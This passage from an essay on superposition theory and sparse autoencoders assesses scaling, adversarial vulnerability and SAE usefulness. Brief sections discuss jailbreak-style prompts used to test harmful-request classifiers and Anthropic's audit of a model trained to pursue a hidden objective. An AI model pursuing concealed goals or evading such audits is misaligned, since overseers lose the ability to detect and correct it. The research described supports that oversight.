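| Loss falls as a power of model size | Yes, in the 2025 version | No | No | No, it was already known |
| Width exponent of about 0.9 in whole models | Yes, given strong superposition | No, but the 2022 model did not use it | Some would | Yes |
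| Squared overlaps of about 1/m in the head | Yes | Not in an earlier publication | No, random vectors would match | Only by being larger |
| Width exponent of about 1 with depth separated | Yes, given strong superposition | Yes, nine months earlier | Some would | Yes |

The last row is a prediction made before the test, and unlike nearly every claim from 2022, it includes a number. The prediction came from the theory as revised in 2025, which still counts as progress by Lakatos's standard. Researchers with no stake in the theory could strengthen the result considerably by training models that differ only in width.

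### Does superposition fade as models grow?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear, persist or increase in large models. The 2025 results partly answer this question. Every model tested, including those with about 70 billion parameters, had overlapping token vectors, and the overlaps shrank as the models became wider.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model of width 1,000 has 50 tokens per dimension, and one of width 10,000 has five. Between those widths, the lower limit on the average squared overlap between token vectors falls from 0.00098 to 0.00008, without the sudden switches seen in the smallest toy models. The token vectors could all be at right angles if the model's width equaled its vocabulary size, but current models are far narrower. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions and more than 128,000 tokens.

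Tokens are unusual features because developers decide how many there are. A model's inner layers may represent millions of concepts, and a larger model can learn rarer ones, so the number of features could grow as fast as the width, or faster. The 1/m rule would still describe the average overlap between well-spread vectors, but a typical input might activate more of them. The measurements therefore support the view that superposition persists in the head while interference weakens with width, but they don't settle whether interference also weakens for the inner-layer concepts that interpretability researchers most want to find.

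At equal width, the toy networks with more superposition had lower losses. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should encourage superposition, so that smaller models can match larger ones. As early support they cite nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster, though the speed may have other causes. An experiment could test the suggestion by increasing superposition in a language model while leaving everything else unchanged. If the suggestion is right, commercial pressure will favor models that are harder for researchers to interpret.

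### Adversarial examples in toy networks

As superposition formed, the toy networks of 2022 became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, because many tiny false signals can add up to more than the bias removes. The training data almost never contain combinations of features that push one output so consistently in the same direction, so training does little to protect the network against them.

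Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions, using a more standard attack. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The dip suggests that the features' arrangement matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training networks partly on attacked inputs. These networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis believed they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition, but Elhage and colleagues had briefly reported the same effect in 2022. In that trial, superposition disappeared completely only when the attacks were 80% as large as the inputs.

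Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task with a known correct answer for every input, including altered ones. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class has the most total evidence. The network must compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, such as 10 dimensions for 30 classes.

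Their network is linear, which makes the best attack easy to calculate. If E is the matrix that turns the input into a hidden vector, and w_a and w_b are the readout directions for classes a and b, then changing the input by δ shifts the score of b relative to a by

(w_b − w_a)·Eδ.

For a δ of fixed length, the shift is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a). If the class directions were at right angles, the attacker would change only the evidence for a and b, but when they overlap, changing the evidence for other classes also increases the shift. This explains why attacks can look like meaningless noise.

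Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But the formula used to calculate the attacks holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so the match mainly shows that the search found the best attack.

Two other results are more informative. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When they made the inputs more correlated, separately trained networks arranged their classes in similar ways, and the share of attacks that also fooled another network rose from 5% to 98%. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that attacks might transfer between networks for this reason. People already knew that attacks transfer, but the dependence on correlations was a new, testable detail, and it held in this setting.

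### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The evidence from realistic networks is much less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. They could not count the networks' features, so they used an SAE's reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. With the same number of active units, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately.

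They could think of no explanation that left superposition unchanged, and added in a footnote that, from Popper's point of view, their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting something surprising even if somebody later finds another explanation. That principle is sound, but another explanation already existed. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had argued that classifiers rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that people can't see, and that robust training makes classifiers stop using them. A network that uses fewer patterns should have simpler activations, which an SAE could reconstruct more easily whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

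The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training first makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. In its experiments, robust networks did drop more features, and the dropped features had interfered more with others than the ones they kept. On this account, superposition depends partly on how many features the network uses, so a correlation between superposition and vulnerability doesn't show which causes the other.

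Gorton and Lewis also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active SAE units in the last part of ResNet18 from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attackers exploit many features at once. A weaker attack raised it only to 128. Testing random changes of the same size would help show whether the increase is specific to attacks.

Bereska and others, as described by Shi and colleagues, estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread over SAE units. Robust training sometimes increased that number, depending on how hard the task was for a network of that size. The two groups measured different things, so neither result refutes the other, but they show that the answer depends heavily on which proxy is used.

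Stevinson and colleagues used the classifier's final readout directions instead of SAEs, much as Liu and colleagues had done with tokens. An ordinary ResNet18 already has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. To vary the number of dimensions available, they inserted a narrow layer just before the final readout in vision transformers, another kind of image classifier. The narrower this layer, the more closely successful attacks followed the pattern of overlaps between classes.

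Shi and colleagues found that robustness stayed low and roughly flat instead of following the same trend. If overlap between classes were the main cause of vulnerability, wider layers should help. Stevinson and colleagues partly explain the flat trend by noting that weight decay can squeeze the classes into fewer dimensions even without a narrow layer. But overlaps earlier in the network, or causes unrelated to superposition, would explain it equally well. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

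Researchers have offered other explanations of adversarial examples for years. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the nearly linear behavior of networks, which lets many tiny changes to the input add up. Others have pointed to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or to irregular boundaries between classes. Superposition theory adds a specific account of which changes should reinforce one another.

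On the four-question test, the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability did follow from the toy model, and Elhage and colleagues published it first, though only as speculation. The main facts about adversarial examples were already known, and rival theories explain most of them. The claim could have failed in the artificial networks, where researchers can control superposition, but it held. In ordinary classifiers, nobody has yet changed superposition alone and measured the effect on robustness, so the claim could hardly have clearly failed there. The link is therefore a confirmed prediction about small networks and a reasonable hypothesis about large ones.

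### Pentagons and other regular shapes

The pentagons and tetrahedra of the toy models have held up worst, as Elhage and colleagues suspected they might. Shi and colleagues report these shapes only from toy models, and even there they depend on the training objective, because a different loss can favor one large block of overlapping features over many small shapes. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a full mathematical account of the arrangements, but only for the original toy model. Real features also tend to occur together, which changes the best arrangement. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between related features can be useful. In one of its networks, the feature for "Christmas" reached only a fifth of its correct value when it appeared alone, but interference from other words improved the result in 81% of the test samples that contained it.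 Such features cluster by meaning, and the clusters look more like the groups and circles found in language models than like regular solids. Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In their toy networks, correlated features tended to be at right angles, moved close together when space was short, and finally merged. Almost any arrangement fits that description unless someone measures how short of space a network is, so finding clusters does little to confirm it. The regular shapes followed from the toy model, were published first, and could have been found in a language model, but Elhage and colleagues had expressed so much doubt about them that their absence counts only slightly against the theory.

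## Outside forecasts and tests on tasks fixed in advance

The predictions examined so far came mostly from people working on superposition, who seldom said what result would prove them wrong. A few researchers, some of them critics, wrote down a test before they knew the outcome. Nearly all of these tests measure whether SAEs are useful, not whether networks store features in superposition.

### Ten predictions about one paper

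On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. He had long complained that interpretability researchers rarely show that their tools beat simpler ones. The table shortens his wording, which appears in full in the Manifold prediction-market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. LoRA, in the fourth row, is a way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of added weights.

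| Prediction | Probability | In the paper, by Casper's count | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a unit look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Researchers pick interpretable units and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
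| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that the data did not contain | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting anomalies by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Adversarial training that perturbs the SAE's units | 10% | No | −0.10 |
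| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen by looking at its units | 5% | No | −0.05 |

Under Casper's scoring rule, a paper gains 1 − p for doing something he had given probability p, and loses p for not doing it. The total is therefore the number of things the paper did minus the sum of all the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. If his probabilities are right, the expected score for each item is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

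This score measures the paper rather than Casper's forecasting, which was very accurate. Everything he gave more than a 50% chance happened, and nothing he gave less than a 50% chance did. The average squared difference between his probabilities and the outcomes was 0.022, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% every time.

He concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, and it had, but only slightly. If the ten items were independent, his probabilities implied a one-in-three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven. They also implied a standard deviation of about 1 in the total score, so −0.74 is an ordinary result.

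Some of the seven also depended on what Anthropic chose to try. Casper suspected that the company was interested in adversarial training on SAE units but wasn't working on it, so the absence of such training doesn't show whether it would have worked.

Readers objected that Casper had undervalued the main result, since nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a model of Sonnet's size. Outside researchers could run many of the experiments he proposed, but not this one. Another reader thought steering Sonnet with the SAE's units was already a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had chosen their edits after seeing which units turned up, and had not compared them with other ways of changing a model's behavior. He wanted a test that started from a list of edits fixed in advance, though he admitted that a fair comparison would be hard because an SAE costs so much to train before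 anyone can use it.

The Manifold question asked whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items within a year, on any model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Its creator presumed that they had not, invited objections, and resolved the question as NO on 2 June 2025. Three items were already done, so a YES would have required five of the seven unlikely ones, and the NO is consistent with researchers having managed anywhere from none to four of those.

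Later in 2024 Casper published eight more predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He gave a 60% chance that it would show SAEs finding and fixing a harmful behavior just as well as standard methods could, and at most a 20% chance to each of the other predictions. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion, because a team with one good result would probably publish it alone. He or she recommended using deadlines instead. In March 2025 DeepMind reported on the usefulness of SAEs, and its main result concerned a task that wasn't on Casper's list.

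None of these predictions follows from superposition. Casper expected the first three because earlier interpretability papers had done the same things, and he doubted the rest because nobody had shown SAEs beating other methods. His forecasts had a date attached and could have failed, but they tested what the research program had achieved, and superposition could be true however many of them came true.

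### Features named in advance

Casper's tenth prediction was about edits that nobody had picked by browsing an SAE's units. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay written soon after the Sonnet paper, applies the same demand to features. It calls for "called-shot" features, chosen in advance as a pool player names the pocket before shooting.

The essay distinguishes two probabilities. Templeton and colleagues had examined how likely a concept is to be present when its unit fires. Someone who wants to monitor a model for deception also needs to know how likely the SAE is to have a unit for deception. A list of impressive units doesn't show this, because it leaves out the concepts the SAE missed.

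As a rough check, the essay compares 22 safety-related units listed for Sonnet's smallest dictionary with those listed for its largest. Seven had a counterpart, such as biological weapons, and 15 did not, including phishing attacks and political revolution. A commenter replied that the published lists weren't exhaustive, and gave an 80% chance that at least some of the missing concepts were in the full dictionary. The objection is fair, and some of the seven matches were also loose. The London boroughs were a better test because the researchers started from a complete list of names. About 60% of the boroughs had a unit in Sonnet's largest dictionary.

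A unit's label can also mislead. According to the essay, the Golden Gate Bridge unit was clearly about the bridge only when it fired very strongly, which was less than 10% of the time (an estimate from a published graph). The essay proposes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the unit fires on it. A researcher can specify a test like this before looking at the unit's activations.

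SAEs have done well on at least one narrow task with features specified beforehand. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, used sentences in which a model must work out who receives something, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers already knew which properties of these sentences matter, so they could build reference features from labeled examples. Edits made with the best SAEs were almost as good as edits made with the reference features, though a researcher hardly needs an SAE to find the features in a task this well understood.

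### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a task that developers care about, recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should already make something possible that was hard without them.

The usual method is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all of a layer's activations. The researchers compared such probes with classifiers that used only one or a few SAE units. They expected the ordinary probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, since they learn directly from labeled examples. They expected the SAE classifiers to have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

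They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE unit could fit the training examples. About 20 units together could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues wrote that this was the opposite of what they had predicted for good SAEs. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

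The team announced the prediction and its failure together, so outsiders can't check which came first. But people are much more likely to invent a successful prediction afterward than a failed one, and the team had put a lot of work into SAEs. In response to the failure, it gave SAE research a lower priority but didn't call SAEs useless. Neel Nanda, a co-author, explained that the decision also rested on other failed applications and on defects such as feature absorption.

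SAEs did help with one part of the project, finding flaws in the training data. A unit for question marks was among the best at separating harmless from harmful training prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this difference and others like it from the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probes too.

### More than a hundred other tasks

A single task might simply be a bad one for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They looked for an SAE advantage under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. (Nanda and Rajamanoharan were also among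 the authors, so the two studies aren't fully independent.)

To avoid choosing a winner after seeing the results, the researchers imagined a practitioner with a set of classification methods, which they called a quiver of arrows. The practitioner would use whichever method did best on validation data, and the researchers scored that choice on separate test data. They then added SAE classifiers to the set and checked whether the test score went up.

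With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs also had no advantage on average when data was scarce or classes were unequal. Validation data would have been misleading in the other two conditions, so the researchers compared SAE classifiers directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. SAEs again showed no overall benefit and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

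For example, a unit that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 at identifying English sentences containing "living room", on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the unit didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Some units in Sonnet's dictionaries had worked in several languages, but a user can't assume that a particular unit will.

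Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on a single dataset. They took each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this method on 60 of the tasks, the share that SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once those probes also had a good way to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

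They also checked whether SAEs were getting better, using eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The SAEs came from *SAEBench*, a standing set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built because it was unclear whether the usual measures of SAE quality mattered in practice. With a shared set of tests, researchers can no longer choose the measure after they see which one favors their design.

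### Steering and the replies to AxBench

Classification only requires reading information from a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a given concept. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE units, so the SAE always had a unit that supposedly matched.

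A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

Telling the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activations for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it, then adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means at detecting concepts. The supervised methods had up to 144 labeled examples per concept and the SAEs had none, but a language model can produce such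 examples cheaply. Wu and colleagues were also promoting their own steering method, though that doesn't explain why SAEs did worse than difference-in-means.

The result left open whether the SAE directions were bad or the labels were wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled the units to address this. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each unit, they measured how well its firing predicted each tag, ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, and kept the 50 best matches. They also favored units that scored well on Dana Arad and colleagues' 2025 measure of influence over the model's output, and they tuned the steering strength separately for each unit.

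On several forums, the chosen units steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The method also worked on a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had held out while developing it. Results were only a little worse without the measure of influence. This is good evidence that the original labels were part of the problem.

The comparison with LoRA is less secure. The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. The new concepts seem to have been easier, because prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that SAE steering had nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, where both methods used the new labels.

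They also started with the units and kept those that matched a tag well, whereas a user starts with a concept and hopes to find a unit for it. Their result shows that some SAE units steer well when correctly labeled, but not that an SAE will have a good unit for a concept named in advance. They describe steering as a kind of "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a unit means than for running a product.

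### Searching for a hidden objective

In all of these tasks, the researcher knew which concept to look for, but an SAE might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of this. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behavior and analysis of its training data.

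The answer was fixed beforehand, so the teams could not redefine success. But they used several techniques, and Sam Marks, who worked on the test, later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. In a larger set of tests since then, AI agents investigated 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. The agents did best with tools that relied only on questioning the model from outside. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest models, but tools that helped there often made results worse on harder ones.

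### What a failure counts against

Marks argued that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find a model's features. So even a perfect SAE, he said, might lose to an ordinary probe.

A simple case supports him. Suppose harmful intent depends equally on 200 features, and an SAE has recovered all of them. A classifier limited to 20 units can use only a tenth of the relevant features. An ordinary probe needs one direction that has the same dot product with all 200 feature directions. Such a direction exists whenever the 200 are linearly independent, as they normally would be in a space with thousands of dimensions. Other features may add some interference, but the probe can still easily outperform the classifier.

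Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score from SAEs, but that a clear gap suggested they had failed to find the right concepts. He said that either harmful intent wasn't one of the model's concepts, or the SAEs were bad. Another participant pointed out that the model might use a concept that almost matches the human one. An SAE that captured the model's concept accurately would then score worse on human labels, so the participant suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's own behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

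DeepMind's researchers also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of units. These probes did worse on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. This counts against the SAE regardless of how many concepts harmful intent involves.

The SAEs' weaker results hardly count against superposition. The success of ordinary probes fits the first part of the theory's hard core, that networks represent features as directions, and none of these experiments measured whether the directions overlap. Better results for SAEs would not have confirmed superposition either, since features that were only rotated away from the neurons, without overlapping, would have produced the same results. People who treated the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration as evidence for superposition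 can't consistently dismiss AxBench as irrelevant to it.

The results weakened an assumption in the theory's protective belt, that an SAE finds the directions a model uses. Marks agreed that SAEs are closer to clustering, which groups similar inputs, than to a method for discovering a model's true directions. He had always expected them to be only a rough tool, but he thought people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds.

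Kantamneni and colleagues suggested repeating their tests on models trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the true features. Researchers could then check whether an SAE that does worse than an ordinary probe has missed those features, which would be a flaw in the SAE, or has recovered them, which would indicate a problem with the task.

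## Did the theory guide discovery or supply vocabulary?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have disappointed on many tasks, but superposition theory could still deserve credit for getting researchers to build them. To judge this, we can ask what would probably have happened if nobody had trained the toy models of 2022. We can infer this fairly well from the documents, because researchers applied dictionary learning to language before the toy models existed.

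### Dictionary learning before 2022

Arora and colleagues arrived at sparse coding in 2016 from a theory of text. They imagined a topic as a point that wanders slowly through the embedding space and makes words with nearby vectors more likely. From this model they proved that, up to one fixed linear transformation, a word's vector is an average of the vectors of the words around it. A word with two senses therefore gets a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words:

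v ≈ (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂) / (f₁ + f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur.

To test this, they created ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both members of each pair with a single invented word. They then trained vectors for the invented words on the altered text. With ten pairs, the trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted ones. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

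For real words, they fitted about 2,000 directions to 300-dimensional vectors and allowed each word at most five. They settled on 2,000 after checking that runs from different random starting points largely agreed. In one test, the algorithm had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20. It found 75% of them, and 65% of its choices were right, similar to the results for non-native English speakers.

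A derivation, a prediction and a test were in print six years before the toy models. But the averaging argument doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. "Tie" would get a mixed vector even if the space had enough dimensions for every sense, because the text uses the same word for all of them. The result is stronger evidence for the method than for the toy models' explanation that networks overlap features to save space.

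Subramanian and colleagues then applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to word vectors. *xSense* (2018) built on their work and linked the decoder's weights to Arora's shared directions. SAE researchers use decoders the same way today.

In 2021, Yun and colleagues moved from studying word vectors to studying the inside of a transformer. They fitted one dictionary of directions to all 12 layers of BERT, reasoning that each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so a direction used early should still be present later. They gave rare words extra weight so that common words like "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate.

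The shared dictionary showed how a meaning developed across layers. The direction for "left" responded to every sense of the word at the input, mostly to departing by layer 2, and only to departing by layer 4. Another direction came to respond to unit conversions in later layers. Of the 200 words that activated it most at each layer, none fitted that pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Directions that were most active late in the network responded to repeated passages or the opening of a biography.

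Lists of strong activations can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Yun and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also editing sentences. Their direction for strings of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on a line from an album review. The activation was 9.2 with different adjectives, 7.8 with three adjectives deleted, and zero on an unrelated sentence.

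By 2021, researchers had fitted dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors, and applied sparse coding to a transformer. According to Bricken and colleagues' history of the method, nobody combined all three until after the toy models.

### What the toy models set in motion

That combination came from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, three months after the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues. Their report begins with the argument that led them to it. If networks store features in superposition, the usual methods for finding directions won't be enough, because they return no more directions than there are dimensions. If superposition works only because few features are active at once, sparse coding is the natural alternative. In a comment on the toy-model paper's web page, they wrote that its results and "the strategic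 picture it paints" had inspired their work. Bricken and colleagues also credit the toy-model paper with prompting Cunningham's project.

People often cite a recent, prominent paper as their inspiration, so such statements should count for somewhat less. But here the reasoning is specific and the dates fit. Without that influence, the sudden interest in large dictionaries would be hard to explain, since Yun's paper had already shown that small ones gave readable results.

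The theory did not show researchers which method to pursue. Elhage and colleagues had described three methods, and Anthropic spent much of the following year trying to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues credited Conjecture with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic still treated them as one option among several.

Without the toy models, somebody would probably have trained a large sparse dictionary on a language model anyway, but later and perhaps with less funding. The idea of superposition would still have been available, because Yun's group and Elhage's both drew on Arora's work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) added a reason to think that the problem was central and that features would greatly outnumber neurons.

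### Where the design came from

An SAE involves many choices, and some owe much more to the theory than others.

| Design choice | Related claim in the theory | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| More units than dimensions | Features outnumber dimensions | Arora and colleagues had done this with word vectors |
| A penalty on activity | Overlap is tolerable only when few features are active | Sparse coding from the 1990s |
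| A one-layer encoder with a ReLU | Networks can read features only by simple means | Conjecture wanted something simple that scales |
| Squared error as the loss | Cross-entropy would favor pooling features | Common practice for autoencoders |
| Separate encoder and decoder weights | A good readout avoids overlapping features | Bricken and colleagues saw the weights diverge in training |
| Resetting dead units | None | Trial and error |
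| Scaling laws for training | None | Practice in training language models |
| Keeping only the k largest activations | None | Earlier work on autoencoders |

The choices in the first two rows follow directly from superposition, but the theory gave no usable numbers for them. An appendix to the toy-model paper comes closest. If each of n features is active with probability p, about pn are active at once, and a result from compressed sensing implies that recovering them takes at least about pn·ln(1/p) dimensions, times an unknown constant. A layer with m dimensions can therefore hold at most about

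n ≈ m / (p·ln(1/p))

features, again up to a constant. That gives about 145 features per dimension if p is one in a thousand, and about 1,090 if it is one in ten thousand. Since nobody knew p or the constant, almost any dictionary size was defensible. Bricken and colleagues tried ratios from 1 to 256 and listed the ideal ratio among their open questions.

The stated reason for using a weak encoder is more distinctive: a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself can't read. Recovering sparse features exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so a language model presumably doesn't do it.

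Shi and colleagues' survey shows why this could matter. A single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k², whereas sparse optimization can work with a width roughly proportional to k. For 100 active features, that means about 10,000 dimensions versus 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. But Conjecture had chosen the same kind of encoder ten months earlier because it was simple and scaled well. Anthropic tried stronger algorithms before settling on it, and gave scale as its first reason. The theoretical argument is good, but it seems to have justified the choice more than prompted it.

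The toy model uses the same directions to store features and to read them, but Bricken and colleagues let the encoder's directions differ from the decoder's. They found that when several units had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were less similar. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a unit's encoder and decoder directions.

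Interference explains why a feature's readout can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Reading the first feature along its own direction also picks up 0.8 of the second. Reading it along (1, −4/3) gives exactly 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and this readout has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first feature's direction. If the features were at right angles, the two directions would not need to differ. Nanda's figure is still weak evidence about the language model, because any dictionary with more units than dimensions has overlapping directions, whatever the model does.

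Later improvements owe less to the theory. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that many units stopped firing during training. At four points in the run, they took units that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset them to respond to inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. This worked better than leaving the units alone or resetting them at random, though it caused sudden jumps in the loss. They supported their modifications with "intuition and anecdotal evidence" rather than controlled comparisons. Conjecture had hoped to use dead units to tell when a dictionary had more units than the model had features. Anthropic treated them as a defect to repair, which made that sign harder to use.

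Scaling laws for dictionaries came from ordinary engineering. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues didn't know how dictionary size or training data should grow with the model. They calculated that a dictionary with 100 units per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would need about 20 billion parameters. Templeton and colleagues later planned their largest run by extrapolating from smaller ones, which required no theory of features.

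Newer activation functions address a side effect of the sparsity penalty, which *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes as shrinkage. For a unit whose direction has length 1 and whose correct activation is a, training minimizes (a − f)² + λf, where f is the unit's actual activation and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so the activation is always too low. A TopK autoencoder avoids this because it always keeps k units active and doesn't penalize their size. This correction follows from the arithmetic of the penalty and would be just as useful for photographs. If anything, the toy theory is a reason not to fix k, because when features are independent and 20 are active on average, the number active varies from input to input by about 4 or 5 either way.

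### Restating a finding without superposition

To test the claim that superposition is only vocabulary, one can describe a finding without the word or the idea behind it, which is that features outnumber dimensions and overlap. If readers would still expect everything they expected before, the theory contributed only vocabulary. Removing the word alone isn't enough, because its definition could replace it.

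The Golden Gate Bridge finding in Claude 3 Sonnet can be described almost completely without superposition: one direction in the model's activations marks mentions of the bridge, and strengthening it makes the model talk about the bridge. Superposition theory also predicts that strengthening this direction will slightly disturb unrelated features, but the demonstration didn't test that. For this finding, it is fair to say that the theory supplied vocabulary rather than guiding discovery.

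Researchers often measure how similarly two networks represent the same inputs by comparing their activations. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis showing that several common measures can be inaccurate under superposition, because they depend on how features overlap as well as which features are present.

For example, two networks can each store four independent features, A, B, C and D, in two dimensions by using pairs of opposite directions. One network pairs A with B and C with D, while the other pairs A with C and B with D. They contain the same information about the features, but they score only 0.5 on linear centered kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. A third network that stores only A and B, as an opposite pair, scores higher against the first, at 0.71, even though it lacks half the features.

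If each network stored all four features at right angles and equal length, the similarity measure would be 1 however the directions were rotated. Superposition is therefore the reason to expect that networks with the same features will look different, and that comparing their recovered features will show a closer match. An autoencoder did restore the match in an artificial setting designed to make recovery possible. In pretrained vision and language models, sparse autoencoder (SAE) units also matched better than raw activations did. This result is weaker evidence, since two SAEs might agree because they group similar inputs in similar ways.

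The rule that loss falls in inverse proportion to a model's width also passes the test, because the expected exponent is derived from the overlaps between features. Superposition theory therefore helps researchers reason about the geometry of many features at once. Displays of single interpretable units have done the most to make the theory famous, but they rely on it very little.

### Organizing theory or loose hypothesis?

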